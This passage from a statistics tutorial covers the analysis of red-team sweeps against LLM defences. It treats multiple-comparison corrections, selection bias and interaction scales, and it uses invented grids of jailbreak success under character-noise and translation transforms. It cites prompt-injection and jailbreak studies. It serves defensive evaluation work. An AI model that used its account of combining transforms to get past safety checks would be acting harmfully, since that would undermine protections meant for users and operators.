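The model also needs care when a cell has no successes, because the best-fitting log-odds is then minus infinity, a problem called *separation*. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that, in a code-editing experiment, the runs were all correct or all incorrect in 81.9% of task-condition combinations. The paper therefore uses a linear model instead, although that model's assumptions about its errors also failed. A Bayesian model can avoid infinite estimates with a prior that makes extreme effects unlikely. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses such a model to analyse attack success, with separate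 random effects for 363 prompts and 18 raters.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes a simpler framework for comparing several models on the same questions. It works equally well for several defences on the same items. The score of model *m* on question *i* is

$$s_{im}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_i+\gamma_{im}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the effect of the model, $\delta_i$ is the effect of the question and $\gamma_{im}$ is the remaining noise. With two models, this gives the same result as a paired t-test. With more, a single overall test asks whether any of them differ, before the pairwise comparisons and the corrections they require.

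Mandujano Reyes tried the framework on six older models with about 7 billion parameters and 1,497 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The overall test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 when the analysis ignored which answers belonged to the same question. An analysis with an effect for each subject but not for each question lost most of this advantage. The standard error of a difference between models was 1.57 points with subject effects alone and 1.30 with both. Likewise, the analysis of a sweep should include a random effect for each item, even if it already has one for each category of harm.

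Yes-or-no labels violate the assumptions of this linear model, so Mandujano Reyes advises checking the results with a logistic mixed model or a rank-based test. The estimated variances are also worth checking, because in an early simulation the software set both random-effect variances to zero, and the model then ignored the clustering without obviously failing.

### Sample size for a five-point difference

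Suppose the true success rates are 20% under one defence and 15% under another. How many items would a sweep need for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level? With one response per item, Miller's sample-size formula for paired comparisons becomes

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference, 0.05, and ψ is the expected share of discordant items. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called the *power*. The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

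| Items that succeed under both defences | Discordant items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (expected by chance) | 29% | 903 |
| 8% | 19% | 589 |
| 12% | 11% | 338 |

A pilot sweep can estimate the overlap. Without one, 903 is a reasonable number to plan for, though the sweep will need more if the defences have opposite weaknesses.

With 200 items, 19% of them discordant, a sweep has about a 37% chance of detecting a five-point difference. The smallest difference it would detect 80% of the time is about 8.5 points. A non-significant result from a sweep of this size is therefore weak evidence that two defences are equally good.

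Detecting large effects takes far fewer items. About 20 items per defence are enough to detect a drop from 60% to 20%, even without pairing, although the formula is only approximate for such small samples. Beyer and colleagues also accept small test sets when effects are large, citing a study that showed very high attack success rates with 50 prompts.

Collecting more responses per item can partly make up for a shortage of items. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The example assumes the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gain would be much smaller for a system like GPT-4o in Luo and Han's test, where a few requests succeeded often and most never did. Testing many pairs of cells requires a stricter significance level for each,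 which further increases the number of items needed.

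## Many comparisons at once and the choice of the best cell

The invented grid has three defence settings and four text conditions. Each text condition allows three pairwise comparisons between the settings, which makes 12 in total. Even if the settings didn't differ, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time, by the same calculation as for 12 repeated attempts.

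The table shows the p-values for all 12 comparisons. They come from unpaired tests because the grid gives only totals.

| Text condition (invented data) | No defence and normaliser | No defence and paraphraser | Normaliser and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text | 1 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Character noise | 0.000006 | 0.11 | 0.0021 |
| Translation | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Translation followed by character noise | 0.0029 | 0.00000002 | 0.0064 |

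Five of the p-values are below 0.05. How many remain significant after correction depends on the correction method and on which tests it covers. Those tests are the *family*, and the *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false positive among them.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and four of the five pass. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so the FWER is at most 5% however the tests are related.

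*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. For *m* tests, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, ending with 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That test and all those after it are not significant.

The thresholds can become less strict because, if the first difference is real, only the other *m* − 1 can be false positives. Software usually reports this correction as adjusted p-values. It multiplies the smallest p-value by *m*, the next by *m* − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

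In the grid, the four smallest adjusted values are below 0.03. The fifth is 0.0064 × 8 = 0.051, so Holm also keeps four results. The test that loses significance compares the normaliser with the paraphraser on the composed transform, where the two defences differ most.

Paired tests could make this comparison pass or fail, depending on the overlap. If the other 11 p-values stayed the same, it would easily pass with the large overlap from the previous section (paired p = 0.0004) and fail with the small overlap (paired p = 0.01).

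The choice between Bonferroni and Holm can also change a decision. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a paper on language-model evaluation, tested seven candidate decision rules as one family. The rule with the largest p-value, 0.040, would have failed under Bonferroni, which sets the threshold at 0.0071. It passed under Holm because the other six rules had already passed, which raised its threshold to 0.05. The paper's procedure then selected that rule using the same data.

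### Which tests belong to the family

The lost comparison has a p-value of 0.0064 in every analysis below, but its adjusted value depends on the family.

| Family | Number of tests | Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| This comparison alone, named in advance | 1 | 0.0064 |
| All comparisons on the composed transform | 3 | 0.0064 |
| Normaliser and paraphraser in every text condition | 4 | 0.019 |
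| The whole grid | 12 | 0.051 |

If the experimenter wrote down before the sweep that this one comparison would decide between the defences, it needs no correction and is significant. If the experimenter only noticed the gap in the finished table, they could have noticed one in any of the 12 comparisons, so the correction has to treat all 12 as the family.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a family as "a set of tests among which one could have chosen a winner". The paper leaves its main comparison unadjusted because the researchers fixed it in advance. By this definition, a family also includes unreported tests that the researchers would have reported had they come out well.

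Researchers can disagree in good faith about which tests belong in the family. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy in language models, applies Holm's method to three groupings of its tests. One result fails the correction when the family contains every comparison in the paper, but passes when it contains only the main hypotheses. The paper adopts the narrower family, partly because the wider one counts a repeat of an existing test as a new test. This reason is fair, since repeating an experiment shouldn't make the original result harder to accept. But this kind of argument is much more convincing if researchers make it before they see the p-values.

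A plan made in advance should also specify how to count the tests. The plan for *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) specified Holm's method but didn't say whether one hypothesis counted as a single test or as one per dataset. Both readings happened to give the same conclusions. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that use computers, reports results both for the family of tests in each part of the study and for the family covering the whole paper. It notes when a result passes in the first but fails in the second. A sweep could do the same for each text condition and the whole grid.

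Adding unnecessary tests to a family makes real effects harder to detect. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) studied corrections for product experiments, which often have a few success measures and many guardrail measures that nobody expects to change. When the family included all of them, Holm's method detected real effects only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more often than Bonferroni. When it included only the success measures, the gain was about 4.5 points. Holm's thresholds become less strict only as tests reach significance, so tests with no real effect keep the thresholds strict for the others.

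### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* controls the *false discovery rate* (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* that passes. That test and all those before it are significant.

In the grid, the fifth p-value is 0.0064 and its threshold is 0.05 × 5/12, or 0.021, so it passes. The sixth is 0.058, above its threshold of 0.025, and none of the later ones pass. The method therefore keeps all five results, including the one that Holm's method drops.

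An FDR of 5% is a weaker guarantee than an FWER of 5%. If a team runs many sweeps and follows up every significant result, on average no more than 5% of its leads in a sweep will be false. That suits a search for weaknesses to investigate, but it is less suitable when a single comparison determines which defence to deploy, because the guarantee applies to the list of significant results as a whole. The usual proof of the guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, and pairwise comparisons that share a defence may not satisfy this.

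The FDR is also easy to manipulate, even by accident, by adding comparisons with obvious answers. If a sweep has ten tests and the smallest p-value is 0.04, that test fails because its threshold is 0.005. If the sweep then gains 40 comparisons with p-values near zero, the 0.04 becomes the 41st smallest of 50 and its threshold rises to 0.041. The test now passes, although nothing about that comparison has changed.

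### Using the correlation between cells

Bonferroni and Holm are often stricter than necessary because they allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests. For example, 12 copies of the same test would have the same chance of a false positive as one, but Bonferroni would still divide the significance level by 12. The comparisons in a sweep overlap less than this, but they share items and defences.

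The *max-T method* estimates the effect of this overlap from the data. For the invented grid, it would need every item's labels, not just the totals:

1. Resample 200 whole items, as described in the previous section.
2. For each of the 12 comparisons, calculate the difference in the new sample, subtract the original difference, and divide by the standard error.
3. Record the largest of the 12 results, ignoring signs.
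4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Divide each original difference by its standard error. It is significant if the result is larger than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Subtracting the original difference centres the results on zero, so the maxima show how large the biggest of 12 differences tends to be by chance. Comparisons that rise and fall together produce smaller maxima, which lowers the threshold. The method controls the FWER, though only approximately in small samples.

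The *Westfall–Young method* usually shuffles labels instead of resampling items. The analyst randomly swaps the defence labels within each item, in the same way for every text condition, then recalculates all 12 p-values. After thousands of shuffles, the adjusted value for the strongest comparison is the share of shuffles in which the smallest of the 12 p-values was at or below that comparison's original p-value. The analyst then removes that comparison and repeats the calculation for the rest, one comparison at a time, never letting an adjusted value fall below the previous one. This is called a *step-down* procedure, and it also controls the FWER if shuffling correctly represents the absence of a difference. The *Romano–Wolf method* is a step-down version of max-T.

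The lost comparison is close enough to the threshold for this to matter. If the cells are independent samples, as the unpaired tests assume, comparisons within a row are still correlated because each setting appears in two of them. By a normal approximation, the step-down max-T test would then give an adjusted p-value of about 0.047, compared with 0.051 under Holm. This would make the comparison significant, but the evidence would hardly change, so it would be unwise to base a deployment decision on which side of 0.05 the p-value falls.

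When cells differ in size, their statistics need to be put on a common scale before the largest is chosen. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tested 738 combinations of identity attributes to see whether language models treat some combinations in ways that the separate attributes don't explain. Some groups were more than 20 times as large as others, and small groups vary more, so a single threshold on the raw statistic would be determined mostly by the small ones. They therefore rescaled every group's statistic before recording the largest value in each of 2,000 artificial datasets with no interactions. A sweep has the same problem if it drops items whose transforms didn't persist, leaving, say, 400 items in one cell and 60 in another.

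Rahul and colleagues also checked the method on other datasets without interactions. Depending on how they summarised the answers, it reported at least one false finding in 4.7% or 8.7% of the datasets, against a target of 5%. When they rounded the answers to a few categories, the figure rose to 20%, partly because rounding created small interactions.

### Corrections in practice

Chandrahas used the evalci library to reanalyse published scores for nine models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The correction for multiple comparisons covers all 36 pairs of models, although the paper discusses only the eight pairs that are neighbours in the ranking. Three of those eight gaps were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. The models' answers to individual questions weren't public, so the tests were unpaired and may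 have missed some real gaps.

All three gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although they ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, because Holm's method doesn't allow an adjusted value to be lower than the one before it. If the other 33 comparisons were all significant, Holm multiplied the smallest of the three p-values by three, so its unadjusted value was about 0.022. The next two had smaller multipliers, and the rule raised their adjusted values to 0.065. In that case, testing only the eight neighbouring pairs would also have given 0.065, because the other 28 comparisons had already passed. Bonferroni would have adjusted the smallest of the three p-values to about 0.17 with eight tests and 0.78 with 36.

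The five significant gaps between neighbours also have the same p-value, 0.0036, which is 36 × 0.0001. This is probably because the tests used about 10,000 random shuffles and none produced a gap as large as the real one. A test based on *B* shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(*B* + 1). With 60 comparisons and only 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible Bonferroni or Holm value would be about 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level.

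Arawjo compared 11 ways of handling multiple p-values, including no correction, in the simulations behind the evalstats package. The simulated tests had 3 to 20 groups. The table shows seven of the methods for yes-or-no data, the usual form of attack labels. Power here is the share of simulations in which the truly best group differed significantly from every other group.

| Method | FWER when no groups differ | Power |
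|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

*Shaffer's method* improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between pairwise comparisons. If two of three defences differ, the third can't equal both, so at least one of the other two pairs must also differ. Once one of the three comparisons is significant, at most one of the other two could be a false positive, so Shaffer's method multiplies the second-smallest p-value by one, where Holm's multiplies it by two.

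The methods that control the FWER differ little in power. Using Romano–Wolf instead of Holm gains about one percentage point, much less than most sweeps would gain from adding items. Benjamini–Hochberg has more power but allows more false positives when some differences are real. Its error rate in the table is as low as the others' only because the table covers the case where no groups differ. In that case every significant result is false, so the FDR and the FWER are the same.

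For p-values, Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf with at least 30 items and Shaffer with fewer. However, if any group has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Romano–Wolf can produce too many false positives, and Shaffer is safer for all the comparisons. This can happen with a good defence even when the sample is large, for example if it lets through 3 of 200 requests. The smallest count in the invented grid is 10, so either method would be suitable.

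### The highest of many cells

Picking the highest success rate in a sweep can mislead even if no significance tests are run. Suppose a sweep has 132 cells, one for each ordered pair of 12 transforms, and each cell has 200 items, a true success rate of 20% and independent errors. The standard error of each measured rate is 2.8 points. The highest of 132 such rates is on average about 2.6 standard errors above the true value, so the top pair would score about 27%. A report that called this pair the strongest attack and gave its success rate as 27% would be wrong, because all the pairs are equally strong and the true rate is 20%.

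An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the cell with the highest observed rate. If the top cell has 55 successes out of 200, or 27.5%, its 95% Wilson interval runs from 21.8% to 34.1% and excludes the true rate. The interval contains the true rate 95% of the time for a cell chosen in advance, but the analyst chose this cell for its high observed rate, which favours cells with large positive errors.

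The same problem affects the rule that a composed transform works if it beats both of its parts, which Bugnot and colleagues used for their 132 pairs. If all three true rates are equal, each transform is equally likely to have the highest observed rate, so the composed one beats both parts about one time in three, or slightly less because of ties. In about 40 of 132 such pairs, the composed transform would appear to beat both parts.

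Such a win can be weak. In the paraphraser column of the invented grid, the composed transform succeeds on 30 items, while noise and translation each succeed on 28. Without a defence, the composed transform succeeds on 80 items, noise on 40 and translation on 30, and differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The analyst can separate these cases with a margin or a test. With rates near 20% and 200 items, the unpaired standard error of a difference is 4 points, so the composed transform would need to lead each part by about 6.6 points to pass one-sided tests at the 5% level. Testing both parts needs no correction, because the claim requires both tests to pass, but checking many pairs still requires a correction for the number of pairs.

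### Estimating the rate of a selected cell

The simplest remedy is to retest the selected cell on new items. In the example with 132 equal cells, the selected cell would score 20% on average on the retest. Because the retest involves only one cell, an ordinary interval is valid without correction. The items must be new requests, not new responses to the old ones.

If the experimenter can't make more requests, they can use half of the items to choose the cell and the other half to estimate its rate. With fewer items for each step, they are less likely to pick the strongest transform, and the interval for the rate is wider.

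For the comparison that was no longer significant after the Holm correction, an unpaired test on 200 fresh items would have about a 79% chance of a significant result if the true rates are 26% and 15%. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because this comparison was picked out for having the largest observed gap between the two defences. A cautious team would therefore plan for more items.

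A hierarchical model can adjust the estimates without new data. It treats the cells' true rates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each observed rate towards the average, an adjustment called *shrinkage*. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell with an observed rate of $\hat p$ is

$$\bar p+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat p-\bar p)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over all cells, σ² is the variance from sampling error and τ² is the variance of the true rates. The sampling variance in the example is 8 squared points. If the observed rates also have a variance of about 8, sampling error explains all of it, τ² is near zero, and the estimate for the top cell falls from 27% to about 20%. If the observed variance is 25, then τ² is about 17 and the fraction is 0.68. A cell that scored 34% would shrink to 29.5%.

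Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a transform that really is exceptional, because it moves that transform's estimate toward the average too. In a search for the worst case, a high raw rate is still a good reason to retest the cell.

Shrinkage also doesn't guarantee control of false positives, so a hierarchical model may still need a correction. Rahul and colleagues tested MAIHDA, a hierarchical model with a random effect for each group, on 30 datasets of rounded answers with no planted interactions. It reported at least one interaction in 29 of them, compared with the 20% for their max-T-style test. Some of these reflected the small interactions that rounding creates, and the experiment tested for interactions rather than high rates, so it is only indirect evidence about selecting cells.

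The third option is to widen the interval to allow for the selection. *Simultaneous intervals* all contain their true rates at the same time in 95% of sweeps, so the interval for the selected cell is also correct at least 95% of the time, whichever cell it is. The *Šidák correction* achieves this for 132 independent cells by giving each interval a confidence level of

$$0.95^{1/132}\approx 99.96\%$$

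For the cell with 55 successes, the Wilson interval widens to between 17.9% and 39.8%, which includes the true rate of 20%. This method requires no new data and no model of the cells, but the interval is often too wide to be useful.

For differences between groups, Arawjo recommends Šidák intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. In simulations with yes-or-no data and real differences, all the Šidák intervals in a set contained the true differences 98% of the time on average. Bootstrap max-T intervals did so 86% of the time on average, and only 3% of the time in the worst configuration. The resampling failed when the data were sparse or lopsided, as they often are for a defence that blocks nearly everything.

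### Exploratory sweeps

Correcting for many tests makes real effects harder to find. If two defences really let through 26% and 15% of requests, an unpaired test with 200 items detects the difference about 79% of the time at the 5% level. The detection rate falls to 45% with a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests and to 21% with a correction for 132. More items can make up for the loss. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a correction for 40 comparisons requires about 2.11 times as many items. By the same formula, 12 comparisons require 1.75 times as many, so the previous section's example would need about 1,030 items instead of 589.

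There is a good argument against correcting for multiple comparisons when the goal is to find possible weaknesses, because a missed weakness may remain in a deployed system, while a false lead only requires one more test. In a sweep with 132 comparisons and no real differences, a team that follows up every p-value below 0.05 would chase about seven false leads, which most teams could manage.

The argument depends on the follow-up happening. Without it, readers will treat the strongest uncorrected results as findings, and selection exaggerates those results most. A reasonable compromise is to use uncorrected p-values or Benjamini–Hochberg to choose a shortlist, test the shortlist on fresh items, and apply Holm's method to those tests only. The report should state how many comparisons the first stage included.

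In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited defences that act on the input. Their main table has 30 cells, for five defences and six open-weight models, and they state that they didn't adjust for the number of cells. They also state that the bold type on cells above the no-defence baseline is descriptive, and that every inferential claim comes with its own test.

Eleven of the 30 cells are above the baseline, which is weaker evidence than it appears for the paper's claim that defences sometimes make models less safe. Seven of the 11 come from the four models with a baseline of zero, whose rates could only stay the same or rise. For the other two models, four cells are above the baseline and six are below, which is about what chance would produce.

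The largest increase is on Phi-4, from 24 successes in 100 without a defence to 38 with SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. Pratap and colleagues attribute this increase to the defence itself. An unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but a Bonferroni correction for 30 cells would require a value below 0.0017.

The same table gives a rough idea of how much the rates vary between runs. The perplexity filter defence flagged nothing in 3,000 records, so its column is in effect a second run without a defence. On Phi-4, the success rate in that column was 11%, which is 13 points below the baseline. The 14-point rise with SmoothLLM is only one point larger than that difference, so the cell is worth testing on fresh prompts but is not yet evidence that the defence does harm.

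## Interactions between transforms, and between transforms and defences

If the separate effects of character noise and translation are assumed to add, the two transforms appear to reinforce each other in the undefended column of the invented grid. Under other reasonable assumptions, the same success rates suggest that they weaken each other.

### A difference of differences

An *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. Noise raises the rate by 15 percentage points on plain text (from 5% to 20%) and by 25 points on translated text (from 15% to 40%), so the interaction is 10 points. Comparing the effects of translation gives the same result, since it raises the rate by 10 points on plain text and 20 on noisy text.

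Write $p_{00}$ for the success rate of unchanged text, $p_{10}$ for noise, $p_{01}$ for translation and $p_{11}$ for both. The interaction is

$$I=(p_{11}-p_{01})-(p_{10}-p_{00})=p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}$$

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses this formula for trials that test two treatments at once, and also gives versions for risk ratios and odds ratios. The formula needs data from all four cells, and both transforms have to persist in the composed text.

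### Four predictions for the composed text

Whether 40% is surprisingly high depends on what the composed text should score if there is no interaction.

| Assumption | Prediction | Observed rate of 40% (invented) | Unpaired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 30% | 10 points higher | 0.06 |
| The transforms act independently | 28.4% | 11.6 points higher | 0.02 |
| The effects add on the log-odds scale | 45.6% | 5.6 points lower | 0.6 |
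| The effects multiply | 60% | 20 points lower | 0.3 |

The interaction is positive on two of the four scales and negative on the other two, and it is significant on only one. An analyst who tries all four and reports the best one has made multiple comparisons without correcting for them.

The additive prediction is 20 + 15 − 5 = 30%. The multiplicative prediction is 60%, because noise makes success four times as likely and translation three times as likely, so together they should make it 12 times as likely. The log-odds prediction applies the same multiplication to the odds of success, p/(1 − p), instead of the rates.

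The independence model comes from research on drug combinations. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* credits it to Bliss, whose example was an organism that can die from either of two compounds, perhaps because they affect different vital systems. It survives only if it survives both, so the survival rates multiply. In a sweep, "survival" means that the attack fails, and the prediction is

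$$1-\frac{(1-p_{10})(1-p_{01})}{1-p_{00}}=1-\frac{0.80\times0.85}{0.95}=28.4\%$$

The division by 0.95 is necessary because some requests succeed without any transform. The usual drug formula omits it, which here would count those successes twice and give 32%.

The independence model also assumes that an item's vulnerability to noise is unrelated to its vulnerability to translation, which is doubtful if some requests are easy to break by any method. *Drug Combinations* gives a version with a correlation *r* between the two vulnerabilities:

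$$E_{\text{both}}=E_1+E_2(1-E_1)(1-r)$$

Here $E_1$ is the larger effect. Assuming that the 10 requests that succeed without a transform also succeed in every other version, noise breaks 15.8% of the 190 that fail without one, and translation breaks 10.5%. The predicted rate for the composed text is 28.4% with no correlation, 24.2% with a correlation of 0.5, and 20% with a perfect correlation, where translation breaks only requests that noise also breaks.

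At the other extreme, noise and translation might succeed on entirely different requests. The predicted rate is then 30%, which matches the additive prediction. If the true rate is 40%, some requests must succeed only when the attacker uses both transforms.

Saying that two transforms "interact" means little without naming the scale, because an interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The increase is the same in both groups, but the outcome doubles in the first and rises by a third in the second. More generally, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that two factors that both affect an outcome always interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

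### Which scale to use

The additive scale suits an operator who wants to know how many more attacks will succeed. If attackers send 10,000 composed requests like those in the grid, an interaction of 10 percentage points means 1,000 more successes than if the separate effects simply added up. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, describes this scale as the accepted choice for public health.

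The same paper recommends the multiplicative scale for causes that act in sequence. Suppose a request must pass two safety checks, which let through 20% and 25% of unchanged requests, so 5% pass both. If noise raises the first check's pass rate to 80% and translation raises the second's to 75%, then 20% of requests pass both checks with noise alone, 15% with translation alone, and 60% with both transforms. The additive interaction is 30 percentage points, even though neither transform influences the other's effect on its check.

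The independence model is a good reference when each transform might get past the defences in its own way. The log-odds scale is useful for comparing models or defences with very different baselines, and its predictions always stay between 0% and 100%. Multiplicative predictions can exceed 100%; with the same 5% baseline, success rates of 40% for noise and 30% for translation would give 240%.

If a factor raises success in one condition and lowers it in another, the interaction remains on any scale that preserves the order of the rates. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes this point about genes and environments. The paraphraser shows such a reversal in the invented grid, raising successes from 10 to 20 on unchanged text and lowering them from 40 to 28 on noisy text. The additive interaction of −11 points has an unpaired p-value of 0.016. But a claim of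 reversal needs both changes to be real, and their p-values are 0.058 and 0.11.

None of these scales can show whether adding a second transform is better than using more of the first. *Analysis of drug combinations* gives an example with two drugs that have identical effects. A dose of 4 of either drug produces 25% of the full effect, and a dose of 8 produces 91%. If 4 of each drug together produced 60%, the combination would count as synergy under both the additive model (which predicts 50%) and the independence model (about 43%), though a dose of 8 of either drug alone would work much better. So before concluding that translation combines well with noise, it's worth testing untranslated text with twice as many misspellings.

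### Floors and ceilings

A defence can't reduce a success rate below zero, which can create an apparent interaction. *False Floors* (2026) cites a test in which hand-crafted attacks through web pages failed in all 140 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the paper's own tests on five models without a defence, attacks through skill files, which contain instructions that an AI agent loads, succeeded 50.5% of the time. A defence that blocked every attack of both kinds would reduce the success rate by zero points for web pages and about 50 points for skill files.

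Ceilings have the opposite effect and push the interaction below zero. Suppose the success rate against a weak model is 50% for unchanged requests, 80% with noise and 75% with translation. The additive prediction for both transforms together is 105%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction has to be negative, however the transforms work together.

Checking which cells are near the floor or ceiling is a simple precaution before interpreting an interaction. *Prior high demand is associated with lower subsequent performance*, a psychology paper, tested whether accuracy in each cell was above the one-in-three chance level and found three cells that were not reliably above it. In a sweep, the practical floor is often the judge's false positive rate, because a cell at that level may contain no real successes.

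Judge errors affect the scales differently. If the true and false positive rates are the same in every cell, judge errors only shrink the additive interaction, because the false positives cancel out. The scales that depend on ratios are very sensitive to errors in a low baseline. In the invented grid, if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4%, the corrected additive interaction is 11.6 points instead of 10. The correction also lowers the baseline from 5% to 1.2%. This raises the log-odds prediction for the composed text from 45.6% to 74%, but the corrected rate for that cell is only 42%.

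### How many items an interaction needs

An interaction combines the sampling error of four cells. If the cells are separate samples of *n* items, the standard error of the additive interaction is

$$\mathrm{SE}(I)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0475+0.16+0.1275+0.24}{200}}\approx 5.4\text{ points}$$

where the sum runs over the four cells. The 95% interval for the ten-point interaction is −0.5 to 20.5 points, so 200 items don't separate it from zero. A sweep would need about 450 items for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size, and about 1,800 for one of five points with similar rates.

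Noise adds 20 points on average over plain and translated text, and the standard error of that average is 2.7 points, half that of the interaction. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many items as detecting an average effect of the same size.

The calculation changes if the analyst has the labels for each item. For item *i*, the contribution to the interaction is

$$d_i=Y_{i,11}-Y_{i,10}-Y_{i,01}+Y_{i,00}$$

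and the standard error of the mean of these values accounts for the pairing. An item that succeeds only in the composed version contributes 1, while one that succeeds under noise and in the composed version contributes 0. The totals in the grid are compatible with a paired standard error anywhere from 2.1 to 7.7 points. The item labels might make the interaction clearly significant, or they might show that it is even less certain than the unpaired calculation suggests.

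### Does a defence work generally?

The same calculation can compare a transform's effect with and without a defence. A defence that works only against the transform it was built to counter will remove that transform's effect and leave the effects of others mostly unchanged. The table shows the effect of noise in percentage points.

| Invented data | No defence | Spelling normaliser | Paraphraser |
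|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of noise on plain text | +15 | 0 | +4 |
| Effect of noise on translated text | +25 | +12 | +1 |
| Interaction of noise and translation | +10 | +12 | −3 |

The normaliser removes the whole effect of noise on plain text but only about half of it on translated text, where the remaining 12 points are unlikely to be due to chance (unpaired p = 0.003). It also does almost nothing to reduce the effect of translation itself. A defence built to correct misspellings in one language would produce this pattern.

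A *three-way interaction* is the amount by which a two-way interaction changes with a third factor. For the normaliser it is 12 − 10 = 2 points, with a standard error of 7, so there is no sign of one on the additive scale. This is consistent with the previous paragraph because the normaliser reduces the effect of noise by nearly the same number of points on plain text (15) as on translated text (13), but that removes the whole effect on plain text and only half of it on translated text. An operator deciding whether to rely on the normaliser should look at the noise effect that remains.

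With the paraphraser, the transforms make much less difference, and all four rates are between 10% and 15%. The paraphraser looks like a more general defence, but the lack of variation doesn't make it a good one, because a defence that let through 60% of requests in every row would also show no effect of noise.

Published attacks differ greatly in how easily a specific defence stops them. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks and eight defences on nine models, most of them released before 2025. One lightweight classifier cut the success rate of the attack with the highest average from 87% to zero, but cut another attack's only from 65% to 59%. Chu, Liu and colleagues found that attacks built from known templates are easy to filter because their prompts look alike. A safety reminder in the prompt lowered every attack's success rate, but only by 3 to 9 points. These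 rates need some caution because the 160 test questions are the ones that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for including many harmless requests.

Defences can also interact with each other. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) measures the separate contributions of defences and notes that finding interactions would require testing all their combinations. Results from Chu and colleagues suggest that these interactions matter. For the attack that succeeds 65% of the time without defences, multiplying that rate by the share of successful attacks that each of the eight defences lets through predicts a success rate of about 9% with all eight active. The measured rate was 19%. The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over models, but it suggests that the defences often block the same prompts.

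### A logistic model for the whole grid

A logistic model can estimate all these effects together. Let *N*, *T* and *D* equal 1 when noise, translation and the normaliser are present and 0 otherwise. For item *i*,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\mu+\beta_N N+\beta_T T+\beta_D D+\beta_{NT}NT+\beta_{ND}ND+\beta_{TD}TD+\beta_{NTD}NTD+u_i$$

where $u_i$ is the item's random effect, as in the mixed model described earlier. The grid has no item labels, so the table below leaves out $u_i$ and treats the cells as separate samples. It converts each coefficient to an odds ratio by taking the exponential, so a value of 1 means no effect.

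| Term | Odds ratio (95% interval, invented data) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_N$ | 4.75 (2.3 to 9.8) | Effect of noise on plain, undefended text |
| $\beta_T$ | 3.35 (1.6 to 7.1) | Effect of translation on clean, undefended text |
| $\beta_D$ | 1.00 (0.41 to 2.5) | Effect of the normaliser on unchanged text |
| $\beta_{NT}$ | 0.80 (0.33 to 1.9) | Change in the effect of noise on translated text, without a defence |
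| $\beta_{ND}$ | 0.21 (0.07 to 0.67) | Change in the effect of noise on plain text, with the normaliser |
| $\beta_{TD}$ | 0.92 (0.32 to 2.7) | Change in the effect of translation on clean text, with the normaliser |
| $\beta_{NTD}$ | 2.71 (0.70 to 10.5) | How much weaker the normaliser's action against noise is on translated text |

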